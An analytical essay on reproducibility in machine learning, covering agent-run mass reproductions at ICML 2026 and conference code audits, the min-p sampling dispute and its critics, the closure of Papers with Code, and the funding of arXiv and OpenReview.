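A verdict on a claim depends heavily on what the participant tested. JIghomena, in *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, examined PipeSD, a system that runs a language model partly in a data centre and partly on a local device. JIghomena gave a commercial language model ten mathematics problems, twice each. The model got 70% of them right, but the test did not measure anything about PipeSD. JIghomena expected four points for the logbook, all at the toy rate.

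Another logbook, also titled *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, covered a paper on training models alongside a detector of bad behaviour. The participant could send questions to a model but couldn't train one, and so correctly marked a claim about the training method as inconclusive. But the participant also described another claim about training as "directionally consistent" with the logbook's results, despite having trained nothing.

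Even a full reproduction could differ from the original experiment. Many papers use language models that are expensive to run through a company's paid service. Participants could replace such a model with a similar open one and still earn full points, unless the model was the paper's own contribution. This usefully tests whether a method works more widely, but a lower result may be due to the new model, and the published number may still be correct.

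Different participants also tested different parts of the same claim. In a reply to ProCreations, who came second on the leaderboard, another user rebuilt the rankings from the event's public data. They found that the judge had marked 405 claims from 240 papers as verified in one logbook and falsified in another. Someone else had verified 142 of ProCreations' 267 falsified claims.

One of these was a mathematical statement about a range of values ending at 2/3. ProCreations tested 2/3 in 60 configurations and found that the statement failed there. A participant called AceVikings found that it held at four values between 0.1 and 0.5, and attributed a failure at 0.66 to slow convergence. The judge rated each logbook on its own evidence and accepted both. But if ProCreations' calculation is right, the statement is false as written, even if it holds at every lower value.

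If the 242 papers with conflicting results are all among the about 510 with a falsified or contested claim, then teams disagreed about nearly half of the papers with a reported problem. The 23% is therefore better read as the share of papers that need a closer look than as an error rate.

### Can a failed run count against a paper?

An agent may fail to reproduce a sound result because it makes a mistake or gives up too soon. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents succeed when they can't choose easy papers. The researchers took 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, chose one central result from each, and set a margin of error and a computing budget. Four agents then each tried to reproduce every result once.

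| What the paper's authors had released | Success rate of the best agent |
|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 41% |
| Code and data | 27% |
| Data only | 15% |

Each row covers only 33 or 34 papers. The four models were also fairly cheap, and stronger models would probably do better. But the agents were clearly responsible for many of the failures. Failed attempts used only 29% of their computing budget on average, and in 63 of the 400 runs the agent implemented the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers.

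At the ICML event, the two leading participants earned full points on 99% and 97% of their claims. Much of this gap probably comes from their freedom to choose papers, since checking a mathematical claim may take little computing. The judge may also have been too generous.

Salunkhe and colleagues also used an automated judge, and compared it with human graders on 396 runs. The F1 score was 0.82, where 1 would mean that the judge and the humans marked exactly the same runs as successful. The judge passed 73 runs. If its mistakes were split evenly between false passes and missed successes, there were about 13 of each. The ICML event used a different judge, and this one had access to all the saved output, so its accuracy is only a rough guide to the accuracy of the ICML judge.

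Chance adds another difficulty. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *ReproBridge*, had five people independently rerun 1,463 results from 36 ICML 2026 papers. They could use coding agents but had to inspect the scripts themselves. A published score counted as compatible if it fell within this range:

mean of the five reruns ± the larger of (3.04 × their standard deviation) and (1% of their mean)

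By this standard, 70.3% of the results were compatible and 12.5% were not. Another 12.7% could not be tested because of missing material or faulty code, and 4.4% required too much computing power or access to restricted resources. The team had already excluded papers without code and some that were too expensive to run, so the figures for ICML as a whole would probably be worse.

For 328 of the compatible results, or 22% of all the results the team examined, the five reruns differed from one another by more than 10% of the published score. If an agent runs such an experiment once and scores 8% below the published result, it hasn't shown that the paper is wrong. Showing that would require repeating the experiment several times, which should be possible with most of the money saved by using agents.

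Agents can also judge a paper without running anything. In *ARA*, Riehl, Marin and colleagues (2026) had a language model map how a paper's data, methods and results fit together, then score whether someone could rebuild the work from the text. Its scores matched human checks 61% of the time. That accuracy might help an editor decide which papers to examine first, but it's far too low to support a public charge of error.

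### The errors that held up and one that didn't

The ICML event uncovered real mistakes. Abid lists a flawed theorem about robustness, as well as counterexamples that short experiments had missed because they appeared only late in a run. One paper's code used a different loss function (the quantity a model learns to minimise) from the one in its theory. In another paper, padding tokens, the filler that makes texts equally long, distorted the evaluation.

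A person could have found any of these faults, but few people would have looked. Checking a theorem or comparing a formula with a line of code doesn't require a computing cluster, so agents may be most useful for finding faults of this kind. Authors contacted by the organisers confirmed several findings and began making corrections.

Other charges turned out to be mistaken. In one case, described by Dong and colleagues, a participant's logbook listed a paper's result as wrong because the running times didn't match. The organisers withdrew the charge when they found that the reproduction had compared times in different units. An experienced researcher would probably have suspected the units first, but the agent had produced a complete report with code and figures, which made a simple mistake look like a serious finding.

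Salunkhe and colleagues write that the organisers re-verified every claimed falsification. This probably refers to the cases the organisers planned to publicise or raise with authors. It can hardly cover every "falsified" verdict on the leaderboard, since the top two participants alone had 427 and hundreds of contradictory verdicts remained.

### A check for $8.50?

The organisers' visible spending was small. On the original event page, Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026), they offered $20 of computing credit to each of the first 750 participants who asked. All 750 places were gone by 17 July, two days after the start. If everyone used the full amount, the subsidy was

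750 × $20 + $4,000 in prizes = $19,000

$19,000 / 2,226 papers ≈ $8.50 per paper

This is less than a hundredth of the $930 that the American Economic Association spends per article, but it leaves out most of the costs. Participants paid for their own coding agents and any computing beyond the credit. They also gave their time, as did the staff who built the event, ran the judge and rechecked disputed findings. Authors who had to check whether criticisms of their papers were correct weren't paid either.

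The agents alone may have cost several times the subsidy. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text about the size of a short word. In repeated audits by Dong and colleagues, agents used an average of 25.13 million tokens per paper. If each ICML logbook took as many, at an assumed average price of $1 per million tokens, the bill would be

6,816 × 25.13 × $1 ≈ $171,000, or about $77 per paper

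The true figure could be much higher or lower, because participants used different agents and some did very little testing. Even so, the running cost is probably well below that of a human check, and it should fall further as smaller models improve. Hughes (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, trained a 27-billion-parameter model, small by current standards, to replicate papers by directing other coding agents. It did better on unseen papers than two much more general models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

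The economists' check, however, ends with a repaired package, whereas the ICML money paid for reports that authors were free to ignore.

### Audits that authors had to answer

The small conference STAI-X 2026 had an agent run the code of its 36 papers. The organisers sent 20 requests to ten teams, who had to settle them all before publication. All ten teams updated their code, and two also revised their papers.

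Dong and colleagues had one agent test each result for at most 30 minutes. A second agent reviewed its findings and decided whether the authors needed to do anything. The human reviewers who approved the requests also compared every redrawn figure with the original. This caught some problems that only checking that the code runs would have missed. For three of the 48 successful runs, the agent still recommended a request because the output was incomplete or didn't match the paper.

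Closing a request didn't always mean that anyone had reproduced the result.

| How the request was closed | Requests |
|---|---|
| The agent ran the code successfully | 9 |
| The agent confirmed that the missing code was now there | 6 |
| Reviewers overruled the agent, which wanted to keep the request open | 2 |
| The authors explained further and reviewers checked | 3 |

Reviewers overruled the agent in two cases, in one of which the agent had reported a calculation as missing when it was in another part of the code. Nine of the 20 requests concerned a single paper, so the audit found serious gaps in fewer than 20 papers. For 68 of the 133 results the agent checked, a full reproduction would have taken more time or computing power than the organisers could spare.

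The agent was also inconsistent. Dong and colleagues repeated the audit three times on the ten papers that had received requests, which contained 39 results. The agent flagged 22 results as needing action from authors the first time, 25 the second and 21 the third. Without the authors' completed checklists, it flagged 28, 29 and 27, so the checklists evidently spared authors some needless requests.

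But authors' statements can also lead an agent to miss a mistake. One team's checklist told the agent to assemble a table from saved results, and in all three audits with the checklist, the agent did just that. Without the checklist, one agent traced the numbers back to the program that generated the data and found that the program used a different threshold from the one in the paper. An author could exploit this to hide something, so a conference would do well to run at least one audit without the checklist.

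MLSys, a conference on computer systems for machine learning, also used an AI agent to check papers in 2026. Dong and colleagues report that authors fixed or explained the problems the agent found, and the agent then checked their responses. For some papers, it examined the authors' training logs instead of repeating the training. This saves a great deal of computing but relies on authors to supply genuine logs. The log check proposed by Hicsonmez and colleagues would also rely on this.

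STAI-X had a big advantage over the ICML event because its organisers could withhold something the authors wanted. It was also small enough for people to read every request. At the same rate, ICML's 6,552 accepted papers would produce about 3,600 requests. A stricter audit like that of Iversen and colleagues, which found about six discrepancies per paper sampled, would produce some 40,000. Reading those 40,000 would take about 6,700 hours, even at ten minutes each.

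### Who reads the reports?

Cheap AI agents have largely solved one part of the incentive problem, which is getting people to attempt reproductions. Few researchers would give up several weeks to repeat someone else's experiment, but more than a thousand people were willing to have an agent do it in return for a small credit, a certificate and a place on a leaderboard. Many may have joined out of curiosity, and it's not clear that they would come back every year. Still, a conference no longer needs large numbers of students to get a first check of its papers.

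The remaining work is harder to reward. The leading participant at the ICML event submitted 363 logbooks in 19 days, or about 19 a day. Someone working eight hours a day would have had 25 minutes for each, hardly enough to read the paper, let alone the agent's code. The scoring encouraged this pace, because a logbook on a paper with five claims could earn at most ten points, whether the experiment took ten minutes on a laptop or a week on a cluster. Two $500 awards, each for a single outstanding logbook, did reward more careful work and required participants to publish a record of the agent's session, but only two people could win them.

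Participants also only had to convince the automated judge. If the judge had the same weakness as the checklist tool that Goldberg and colleagues tested, it would reward persuasive logbooks. Salunkhe and colleagues report that the organisers told the judge to distrust an agent's own assessment. That should help, but someone still has to check the judge's decisions.

Mass checking creates new work for authors. An agent may take an hour to produce a wrong accusation and the paper's author a day to refute it, which earns no credit. A busy author who receives three reports, one of them nonsense, may stop reading them and could then miss a real error described in the next. STAI-X has a person approve each request, which protects authors from much of this, but conferences already struggle to find reviewers, and approving requests would add to their work.

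Agents could also save authors work. Wang and colleagues had an agent turn the released code of the 36 ICML papers into a complete package, with working installation instructions, a program to start each experiment and a guide explaining every repair. Other agents then tried to repeat 1,029 results that people had already reproduced. Their average success rate rose from 76.4% with the original code to 92.6% with the package, and they spent 19.7% less on using the models, not counting the cost of making the package. An author who once needed a week to tidy up code could leave much of that work to an agent, and a reader could have an agent do it if the author hadn't.

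But the reader needs some code to start with. Of the 742 ICML "spotlight" papers that Wang and colleagues considered, only 241 had public code and weren't purely theoretical. For papers without code, the best agent tested by Salunkhe and colleagues succeeded about one time in seven. Researchers with the most to hide can therefore still protect themselves by withholding their code, because a failed attempt to rebuild their method will look like the agent's fault.

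Mistakes in the reports are also hard to correct. Hugging Face froze all the verdicts at the deadline but keeps the leaderboard and logbooks online as a public record. A participant who discovers after the deadline that a "falsified" verdict rests on a mix-up can edit the logbook, but the judge won't reassess it.

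## Correcting a published result: the dispute over min-p sampling

When someone finds a mistake in a published paper, the paper stays unchanged until its authors or publisher act. Machine-learning conferences have hardly any procedure for correcting papers. In 2025, three researchers at Stanford University challenged one of that year's most praised papers, on a method called min-p sampling, and both sides left an unusually full public record of the dispute.

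### How min-p picks a word

A language model writes one token at a time. For simplicity, treat each token as a word. At every step the model gives each word in its vocabulary a probability, and a procedure called a sampler draws one at random. Basic sampling can draw any word, however unlikely. Top-p sampling keeps only the likeliest words, up to a fixed total such as 90%. Min-p keeps every word whose probability reaches a set fraction of the likeliest word's:

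cutoff = fraction × probability of the likeliest word

Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), who introduced the method in *Turning Up the Heat*, give an example in which the five most likely words have probabilities of 80%, 7%, 3%, 2% and 1%. With a fraction of 0.1, min-p's cutoff is 8%, so it keeps only the first word. Top-p set to 90% keeps the first three. If the probabilities were more evenly spread and the top word had only 20%, min-p's cutoff would drop to 2% and it would keep more words.

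The difference matters most at high "temperature", a setting that evens out the probabilities to make the text more varied. In another of their examples, a model has to supply the word for what is refracted, reflected and dispersed to make a rainbow. At temperature 1, the model gives "light" a probability of 98.3%. At temperature 3, this falls to 34.4%, with "sunlight" at 8.1%, "water" at 3.4% and a long tail of worse words. Top-p removes so little of the tail that "light" comes up only 38% of the time. Min-p leaves only "light" and "sunlight", so "light" comes up 81% of the time.

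### The claims and the honours

Nguyen and colleagues posted their paper in July 2024, claiming that min-p improves both the quality and the diversity of text, especially at high temperatures. Their evidence was benchmark scores, human ratings, ratings by another language model, and the method's popularity with programmers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the small model Mistral 7B scored 18.4% with min-p and 0.7% with top-p at temperature 1.5. At temperature 0.7, top-p scored slightly higher.

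ICLR 2025 accepted Nguyen and colleagues' min-p paper as an Oral, a talk reserved for about the top 1% of submissions. The paper had the conference's 18th highest review score that year.

A Stanford PhD student then spent three months trying to improve on min-p. He came to believe that he could make any sampler win by choosing which results to show. His colleagues re-examined the original evidence, and in June 2025 Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch published their findings in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*.

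### The ratings by people

Nguyen and colleagues had asked people to rate stories from 1 to 10 for quality and diversity, and 54 participants passed the attention checks. The version of the paper that ICLR reviewed compared min-p only with top-p. It didn't mention the ratings for basic sampling, which made up a third of all the scores in the public data file. These ratings weakened the case for min-p. At temperature 1, in the setting meant to produce varied stories, the average quality scores were 8.02 for min-p, 7.96 for basic sampling and 7.67 for top-p.

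The paper claimed that min-p scored higher than top-p "across all settings", based on a single statistical test that pooled all the ratings. Half of the settings were "low diversity" ones, in which top-p could choose only from the most likely words that together made up 10% of the probability. That usually leaves one word to choose from, and participants rated the resulting stories about 2 out of 10 for diversity, which lowered top-p's average.

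Schaeffer and colleagues left out the low-diversity settings, which Nguyen and colleagues had themselves called experimental, and tested the other 12 comparisons separately (two measures, three temperatures and two rival samplers). Min-p was significantly better in five. Anyone who runs 12 tests has a good chance of a false positive, so they also applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold by the number of tests:

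0.05 / 12 ≈ 0.004

Only one comparison passed: quality against basic sampling at temperature 3.

The min-p paper clearly claimed too much, but Schaeffer and colleagues also go too far when they write that their reanalysis demonstrates that min-p did not outperform the other samplers. Min-p had the higher average in all 12 comparisons, though often by very little, and a small study can easily miss a small advantage. Every participant also read the same three stories for each setting, so an unusually good batch would have raised min-p's score with all 54 people, and no statistical test can correct for that.

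### The judge, the benchmark and the GitHub stars

The third kind of evidence came from GPT-4 Turbo, which compared creative writing from each sampler with output from basic sampling. Nguyen and colleagues reported the higher of two win rates for min-p (52.0% rather than 50.1%) and the lower of two for top-p (50.1% rather than 50.4%). Each figure has a margin of error of about 3.7 points, so the differences mean little.

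Min-p had also received about twice as much tuning as top-p and ten times as much as basic sampling. Trying more settings tends to raise the best score even when no setting is better than the others. If all settings are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of one point, the best of two scores will be 0.6 points too high on average, and the best of twenty will be 1.9 points too high. Min-p's top win rate, 56.5% at temperature 1.5, may be partly due to this kind of luck, because a repeat with another seed, listed in the paper's appendix, gave 52.9%.

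To tune every sampler equally, Schaeffer and colleagues ran GSM8K on 18 models with four samplers, 31 temperatures and up to six cutoffs per sampler, three times each. They drew the same number of settings at random for every sampler, kept each sampler's best score, and averaged over 150 draws. In a blog post, Schaeffer (2025) reports that the sampler made little difference for 15 of the models and that top-p did better on the other three. The experiments took about 6,000 hours on A100 chips, which would cost about $12,000 at an assumed $2 an hour.

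Nguyen and colleagues mostly compared samplers at the same temperature, while Schaeffer and colleagues compared each sampler's best result at any temperature. Min-p does preserve far more accuracy at high temperatures. But at temperatures up to 0.5, the original paper's appendix also shows little difference between the best scores for Mistral 7B, which were 40.3% with min-p and 40.0% with top-p. Users have no reason to raise the temperature when they want correct answers, but they might when they want varied stories, and the critics ran no new experiments on creative writing. They also didn't test min-p cutoffs above 0.3, although the appendix lists a score of 44.1% for a cutoff of 0.7. Min-p may therefore have an advantage in some settings, but the original paper hadn't established the general advantage it claimed.

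The popularity figures were the easiest to check. Nguyen and colleagues had written that over 54,000 GitHub repositories used min-p, with a combined 1.1 million stars. Schaeffer and colleagues added up the stars of eight leading language-model repositories and got only 453,000. The larger number came from searching GitHub for "min-p", which also finds many unrelated files. Three of the four ICLR reviewers and the area chair had praised the method's adoption.

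### What the authors and the conference did

Nguyen and colleagues met their critics twice and conceded several points. On 15 March 2025, after ICLR had finished reviewing, they added the missing ratings to the final version. They also withdrew the GitHub figures, but replaced them with star counts for entire software libraries that include min-p. Schaeffer and colleagues compare this to publishing a book and then claiming credit for the library.

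Nguyen and colleagues also ran a second human study. The first study's software applied the temperature after the cutoff instead of before it, which weakens the effect of any cutoff, so the study may have been unfair to min-p. The second used different software, longer stories and better-vetted participants. Nguyen and colleagues say that it reinforced their findings. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that min-p led only in conditions where it scored lower than it did elsewhere, and that one of its averages, printed as 7.80, should have been 5.80.

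By November 2025 the authors had softened the paper further. They removed the claim that participants "frequently noted" min-p's superiority, reported top-p's better win rate, and thanked Schaeffer and Kazdan for constructive discussions. They still concluded that min-p "consistently outperforms existing methods in both quality and diversity".

ICLR did much less. In *Why ML Conferences Have Lost Legitimacy*, Schaeffer (2026) writes that the program chairs told the critics to post a comment on OpenReview. The paper kept its review scores and its selection as an Oral, although it no longer contained a figure that had impressed the reviewers. Schaeffer calls that figure "fabricated", but a careless search explains it at least as well.

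| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | Nguyen and colleagues post the min-p paper |
| Early 2025 | ICLR accepts it as an Oral |
| 15 March 2025 | The authors add the missing ratings to the final version |
| June 2025 | Schaeffer and colleagues post their critique |
| November 2025 | The authors soften the paper again |
| April 2026 | Schaeffer describes rejections and an ethics referral |
| November 2026 | NeurIPS announces the critique among the accepted reproducibility papers |
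| 10 December 2026 | Scheduled presentation in Sydney |

### Seventeen months to an award

Reviewers were much harder on the critique. According to Schaeffer, one called it unprofessional, and another objected to "going after" a single paper or group. The critics therefore added a second case and general standards for evaluation before submitting to ICML 2026. A reviewer there found the standards "largely well known", and ICML referred the paper for an ethics review, which advised the critics to neutralize the paper's accusatory framing. This is one side's account, and the reviewers may have had good reasons that Schaeffer leaves out. The language in his blog post is certainly accusatory.

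Several reviewers suggested that the critics submit to the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge instead. The critics eventually did, and the challenge, by then a NeurIPS track, gave them one of its two Outstanding Paper Awards for 2026. The critique took 17 months to get a place at a conference, while the original paper had won its honour within about half a year of going online.

Meanwhile, other researchers kept building on min-p. *Top-H Decoding*, published at NeurIPS 2025, treats it as the state of the art and reports beating it by up to 25.63% on creative writing. A prize-winning paper at the same conference found that language models give very similar answers. It tested min-p as a remedy, found little improvement, and concluded that the solution must lie in training. Schaeffer objects that if min-p doesn't increase variety in the first place, this test can't rule out better samplers.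 He is right, though his objection doesn't affect the paper's main finding. The critique appeared a month after the NeurIPS deadline, too late for either submission to take it into account. But ICLR 2026 also gave an Oral to a paper on a sampler called p-less, which used min-p as one of its main baselines, and Schaeffer finds the same unequal tuning there.

Schaeffer didn't publicly thank the people who helped with the critique because, he wrote, questioning published work "carries a high cost with almost no personal upside". Earlier in his career he had failed to reproduce a line of work published in Nature and at NeurIPS, and people had accused him of incompetence. When he finally published a refutation, more than a dozen researchers told him privately that they had also failed to reproduce the work.

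### Openness made the authors easier to criticize

Nguyen and colleagues had released more than most authors do. Without their file of individual ratings, nobody outside the team could have known about the missing sampler, rerun the statistical tests or spotted the 7.80. Public win rates revealed the selective reporting, and the critics started their GSM8K experiments from a notebook the team had posted. ICLR's public reviews showed how much weight the GitHub figures had carried.

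If the min-p authors had kept their code and data private, critics could still have counted GitHub stars and tested the method on GSM8K, since it takes only a few lines of code. But they couldn't have made most of their criticisms of the human ratings. A team with equally weak evidence and no public data would have kept a better reputation. This perverse result might well lead an author who has watched the dispute to release less next time.

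Openness also let Nguyen and colleagues point out a mistake by their critics, because they knew exactly what the critics had run. The public notebook used a prompt format meant only for Llama models, and the critics had copied that format for all the other models. When the critics repeated the experiments with the standard format, they got nearly the same results, except that min-p did better on two models.

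### Many errors, few retractions

Unequal tuning is only one way to get a misleading score. Another is data leakage, in which information from the test data reaches the model during training. Suppose a model classifies 80% of new scans correctly, but 50 of the 200 scans in its test set were also in its training data, and it has memorized those. Its measured accuracy will be

(50 × 100% + 150 × 80%) / 200 = 85%

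Anyone who reruns the code will get 85% too. López-Moreno and colleagues cite Kapoor and Narayanan, who counted 648 papers affected by leakage. Those papers come from sciences that use machine learning as a tool, so the count is weak evidence of the rate at machine-learning conferences. López-Moreno and colleagues also cite a study of 18 recommendation algorithms from top conferences. Only seven were reproducible, and simple methods could beat six of those.

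Retractions are much rarer. Hicsonmez and colleagues cite a study that put the retraction rate for AI papers at 0.05%. At that rate, the 5,290 main-track papers of NeurIPS 2025 would produce two or three retractions. Most faulty papers don't warrant retraction, which is meant for results that nobody should rely on. Still, the rate is probably this low more because conferences lack a retraction procedure than because bad papers are rare. Conferences have no standing editorial board that could remove a paper, and authors almost never withdraw one voluntarily.

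Even retraction doesn't stop people from citing a paper. The same study found that some papers received up to eight times as many citations after retraction as before. The increase may be less serious than it sounds, because a paper retracted soon after publication has had little time to collect citations.

### A conference track for refutations

In *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, June 2025), the min-p critics and eleven colleagues proposed that the big conferences review and publish criticism of earlier papers. Reviewers would ask whether a critique is rigorous, constructive and about something that matters. The criticized authors would take part in the review, and the conference would link the critique to the original paper. NeurIPS created a similar track for datasets when it found that its main track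 gave people too little reason to work on them.

Besides failed reproductions, the proposal covers papers that report correct numbers but draw the wrong conclusion from them or start from an unrealistic assumption. At present, criticism of such papers often ends up on social media or in little-known journals. One published critique of a well-known paper on how small changes to an image fool a model has 2% of the original's citations. In another case, a researcher found that a paper had compared its new training method with a badly tuned rival, but he posted this only on Twitter because he thought nobody would value a publication.

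The main tracks already accept some strong critiques, and NeurIPS gave an award to one, a 2021 reinforcement learning paper that questioned years of apparent progress. This is an obvious objection to the proposal by Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, who answer that such papers face indifferent reviewers, and sometimes reviewers with ties to the work being criticized. The min-p critique's later rejections are consistent with this, but they are one case, and the proposal relies heavily on anecdotes, several of them about its own authors' disputes.

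A special track might also attract petty or hostile submissions, and a refutation can itself be wrong. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues mention critics of a defence against image manipulation who found errors in their own experiments and had to revise their claims. Involving the original authors should catch some of these mistakes, as it did with the prompt format. But they could also obstruct the process, so someone neutral would have to decide.

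I think the proposed standard of significance is a bigger weakness. Reviewers would favour critiques that address influential papers and overturn widespread beliefs. That makes sense for a conference with limited space, but it rewards dramatic findings. A researcher who used 6,000 hours of computing time and found that a famous method worked as described would have nothing to submit.

The reproducibility track at NeurIPS now does part of what the proposal called for, and it gave an award to the paper that the proposal had offered as a model submission. But NeurIPS can't add a correction to an ICLR paper.

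### Badges for checks after publication

López-Moreno and colleagues want the publisher of the original paper to take responsibility. Independent researchers would pick a published paper, test it, and submit a report with their code, the claims they checked and a comparison of the results. For conference papers, the report would go to the publisher of the proceedings, because organizing committees change every year. Reviewers, including the original ones where possible, would judge only whether the evidence supports a badge, without having to run anything.

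A paper could earn separate badges for reproduction and replication. To claim replication, researchers would have to declare any access to the original code, and having a coding agent translate that code wouldn't count as replication. If a check failed, the authors could respond. The publisher would link a confirmed negative report to the paper and consider a correction or retraction. López-Moreno and colleagues suggest starting with five to ten papers at one journal over six months, and measuring how long the work takes.

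This would reward the careful confirmation that a refutations track excludes, but it would give editors more work, and people might fabricate reports to improve their CVs. López-Moreno and colleagues propose investigating the team behind a badge if the paper later proves irreproducible. That could deter honest checkers, who may simply have missed something. Checkers might also pester authors for data the authors aren't free to share, in which case the advice is to choose another paper.

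The incentives also favour confirming published results, because a successful check leads to a badge, while a failed one leads to a linked report and probably a dispute with the authors.

Min-p might well have qualified for both badges. Its code was public, the method is easy to rebuild, and Nguyen and colleagues cite other developers who confirmed its benchmark results at medium and high temperatures. A checker who compared numbers would have found most of them correct. The problems were the missing ratings, the uneven tuning and the conclusions. López-Moreno and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit. A common benchmark for learning from networks contained wrong values that affected six years of research, and their badges wouldn't have caught those either.

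## The loss of a shared record: Papers with Code, 2018 to 2025

Researchers who want to check a paper need its code, and they can't judge its results without knowing how well rival methods did. From 2018, machine-learning researchers could look up both on a free website called Papers with Code. Facebook, now Meta, bought the site in 2019 and closed it in July 2025.

### What the site recorded

Each paper had a page with links to the authors' code and to versions by other people. The site also kept leaderboards, which ranked methods by their scores on a benchmark. López-Moreno and colleagues explain that anyone could submit a result, whether or not they had written the paper, and that a program helped by extracting results from the tables in preprints.

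The links to other people's code made the site a rough index of replications. Few people who rebuild a method publish a paper about it, so without the link, readers of the original paper might never learn that the new code existed. The index was rough because a listed program might not reach the published score, or might borrow from the original code.

In February 2019 Papers with Code covered more than 60,000 papers, according to Tian (2019). Users could edit everything, and the site kept earlier versions. Its team had labelled more than 1,600 recent abstracts by hand, and its co-founder Robert Stojnic invited Reddit users to help with the rest. The course provider Coursera, citing a blog post by Stojnic, gives a lower figure of 18,000 papers, which may include only those with code. It also reports 1,500 leaderboards and over 1,000 tasks.

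The leaderboards mostly repeated what papers reported, including any mistakes. In October 2019 the team launched Sotabench, which tested models directly from their GitHub repositories. In *Sotabench*, Wan (2019) describes a mostly positive reception, although one user wanted a way to report cheating.

### Facebook's promise

Atlas ML, a start-up founded by researchers and engineers from the University of Cambridge, supported the site at first. Facebook bought the company in December 2019 for an undisclosed sum. In the announcement quoted by MergerLinks (2019), Stojnic praised Facebook as a strong advocate of reproducibility and open access. Users were also assured that the site would remain a "neutral, open and free resource".

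Other organisations soon came to rely on it. Meta AI's *New code completeness checklist and reproducibility updates* (2020) announced a Papers with Code checklist for judging whether a code repository was complete. NeurIPS made the checklist part of its code submission process that year. arXiv, the free archive where most machine-learning researchers post their papers, began linking papers to the code listed on the site. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge used the site to find participants, and Stojnic co-wrote the 2022 edition's editorial with Sinha and colleagues.

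The site closed on 24 or 25 July 2025. Users looking for an explanation found no announcement from the team. López-Moreno and colleagues suggest that maintaining the site no longer suited its owner's priorities, which is plausible, though they cite no statement from Meta. The site was still free when it closed, but the promise to keep it free and neutral had not covered how long Facebook would run it.

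### What survived

López-Moreno and colleagues write that some of the information is not fully recoverable, including the historical result tables, the links between papers and independent code, and the links between datasets and benchmarks. Volunteers had entered much of this, so the papers' authors may not have copies.

The loss may be only partial. Coursera reports that the Papers with Code data are still publicly available, and CodeSOTA, a website that hopes to replace Papers with Code, sends readers to an archive for the history. CodeSOTA would benefit from exaggerating the loss, so its referral is fairly credible evidence that the archive is useful. Papers with Code had released its data under a licence that let anyone copy and republish them with credit, which made an archive possible without the owner's help.

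The maintained service is certainly gone. Researchers can no longer search the site by task, add a result, or connect their own software to its live data. An archive can still show whether a paper from 2021 held the record it claimed, provided someone had entered the rival scores, but it can't show an author which method to beat in 2026.

Hugging Face, the company behind the mass reproduction of ICML papers, said it would continue the work of Papers with Code. That site took results from any source, but Hugging Face's leaderboards accept only results from models that anyone can get from its platform and that work with its evaluation tools. This makes scores easier to check, but it excludes companies that keep their models private, so the top entry may not be the best result in the field. A method like min-p also has no obvious place on these leaderboards, since it's a sampler rather than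 a model.

A more direct revival began in 2026. Niels, a member of Hugging Face's open-source team, wrote on Hacker News that he was using AI agents to read papers and build leaderboards. He was checking the results himself and had so far included only prominent papers he knew to be among the best in their area. Agents can evidently replace many of the volunteers who typed in numbers, but one employee can't check tens of thousands of papers. The new site's default list also favours papers whose code is gaining GitHub stars fastest, so an obscure paper with a wrong score is unlikely to appear there.

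### Why nobody had to pay

A free record can be worth far more than it costs and still have no one willing to fund it. Suppose a site costs $1 million a year to run and saves 100,000 researchers two hours each. At $40 an hour, the time saved is worth $8 million.

value to all users: 100,000 × 2 × $40 = $8 million

value to one user: 2 × $40 = $80

The site is worth eight times its cost, but each researcher gets the $80 whether or not they contribute. Even a university with 500 users gains only $40,000, so it has no reason to cover the whole bill. A large company might pay to help its reputation or attract staff, but it can stop when its plans change.

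The volunteers had a similar problem. Authors had good reason to enter their own results, because a place at the top of a leaderboard brings attention. Someone who entered a rival's result or linked to a stranger's replication helped later readers but gained no publication or citation that a hiring committee would count. Volunteers had even less reason to record failed attempts to reproduce a result. López-Moreno and colleagues mention Papers Without Code, a public list of papers that people had reportedly failed to reproduce, but it doesn't seem to be widely used.

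López-Moreno and colleagues see the closure as another reason for journals and proceedings to themselves keep the links to checks. Publishers usually last longer than start-ups, though they can lose files too, as happened at Biostatistics.

### How arXiv and OpenReview are funded

arXiv, a larger service, has also had to find steadier support. It began in 1991 on a computer under its founder's desk, when it received about ten papers a month. It now averages 24,000 a month and needs nearly 30 staff. On 1 July 2026 it left Cornell University and became an independent nonprofit. Physics Today (2026) attributes the move to a search for funding and autonomy. arXiv expects some foreign donors to be more comfortable giving to a separate organisation than to an American university.

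Cornell and the Simons Foundation, a charity that supports science, set up the new organisation and appointed its first board of directors. They can keep their formal role as members for up to five years. In September, Boboris (2026) announced $17.2 million from Simons Foundation International, the trading firm XTX Markets and the Siegel Family Endowment, spread over three to five years. At 288,000 submissions a year, that is

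over five years: $17.2 million / (5 × 288,000) ≈ $12 per submission

over three years: $17.2 million / (3 × 288,000) ≈ $20 per submission

Libraries, universities and research laboratories also pay to be arXiv members, so the total budget is larger. The new money will run out between 2029 and 2031, and the founders' formal role ends by 2031 at the latest.

OpenReview, the nonprofit website that most big machine-learning conferences use for peer review, is in a weaker position. In December 2025, *A Message from AI Research Leaders* (Pineau, Precup and colleagues, 2025) called it "chronically underfunded". OpenReview had handled more than 278,000 submissions that year for over 1,300 conferences and workshops, with less than a third of arXiv's staff, which would be fewer than ten people. Pineau and colleagues write that the number of submissions exceeded arXiv's, although at arXiv's current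 rate the two are about equal.

The appeal followed an attack on the site that affected several conferences. The letter's eight signatories, one of them anonymous, together pledged $1 million. NeurIPS announced a $500,000 gift in *Supporting Our Community’s Infrastructure* (2025), or about $23 per main-track submission that year. ICML promised in *To Our Reviewers* (2025) to double its donation, to pay for more staff, better security audits and rewards for people who report software flaws. ICLR has also doubled its regular contribution.

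| Service | Who runs it | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with Code | Meta, until July 2025 | Meta |
| arXiv | Its own nonprofit since July 2026 | Foundations, a trading firm, member institutions |
| OpenReview | A nonprofit | Conferences, companies, foundations, individuals |

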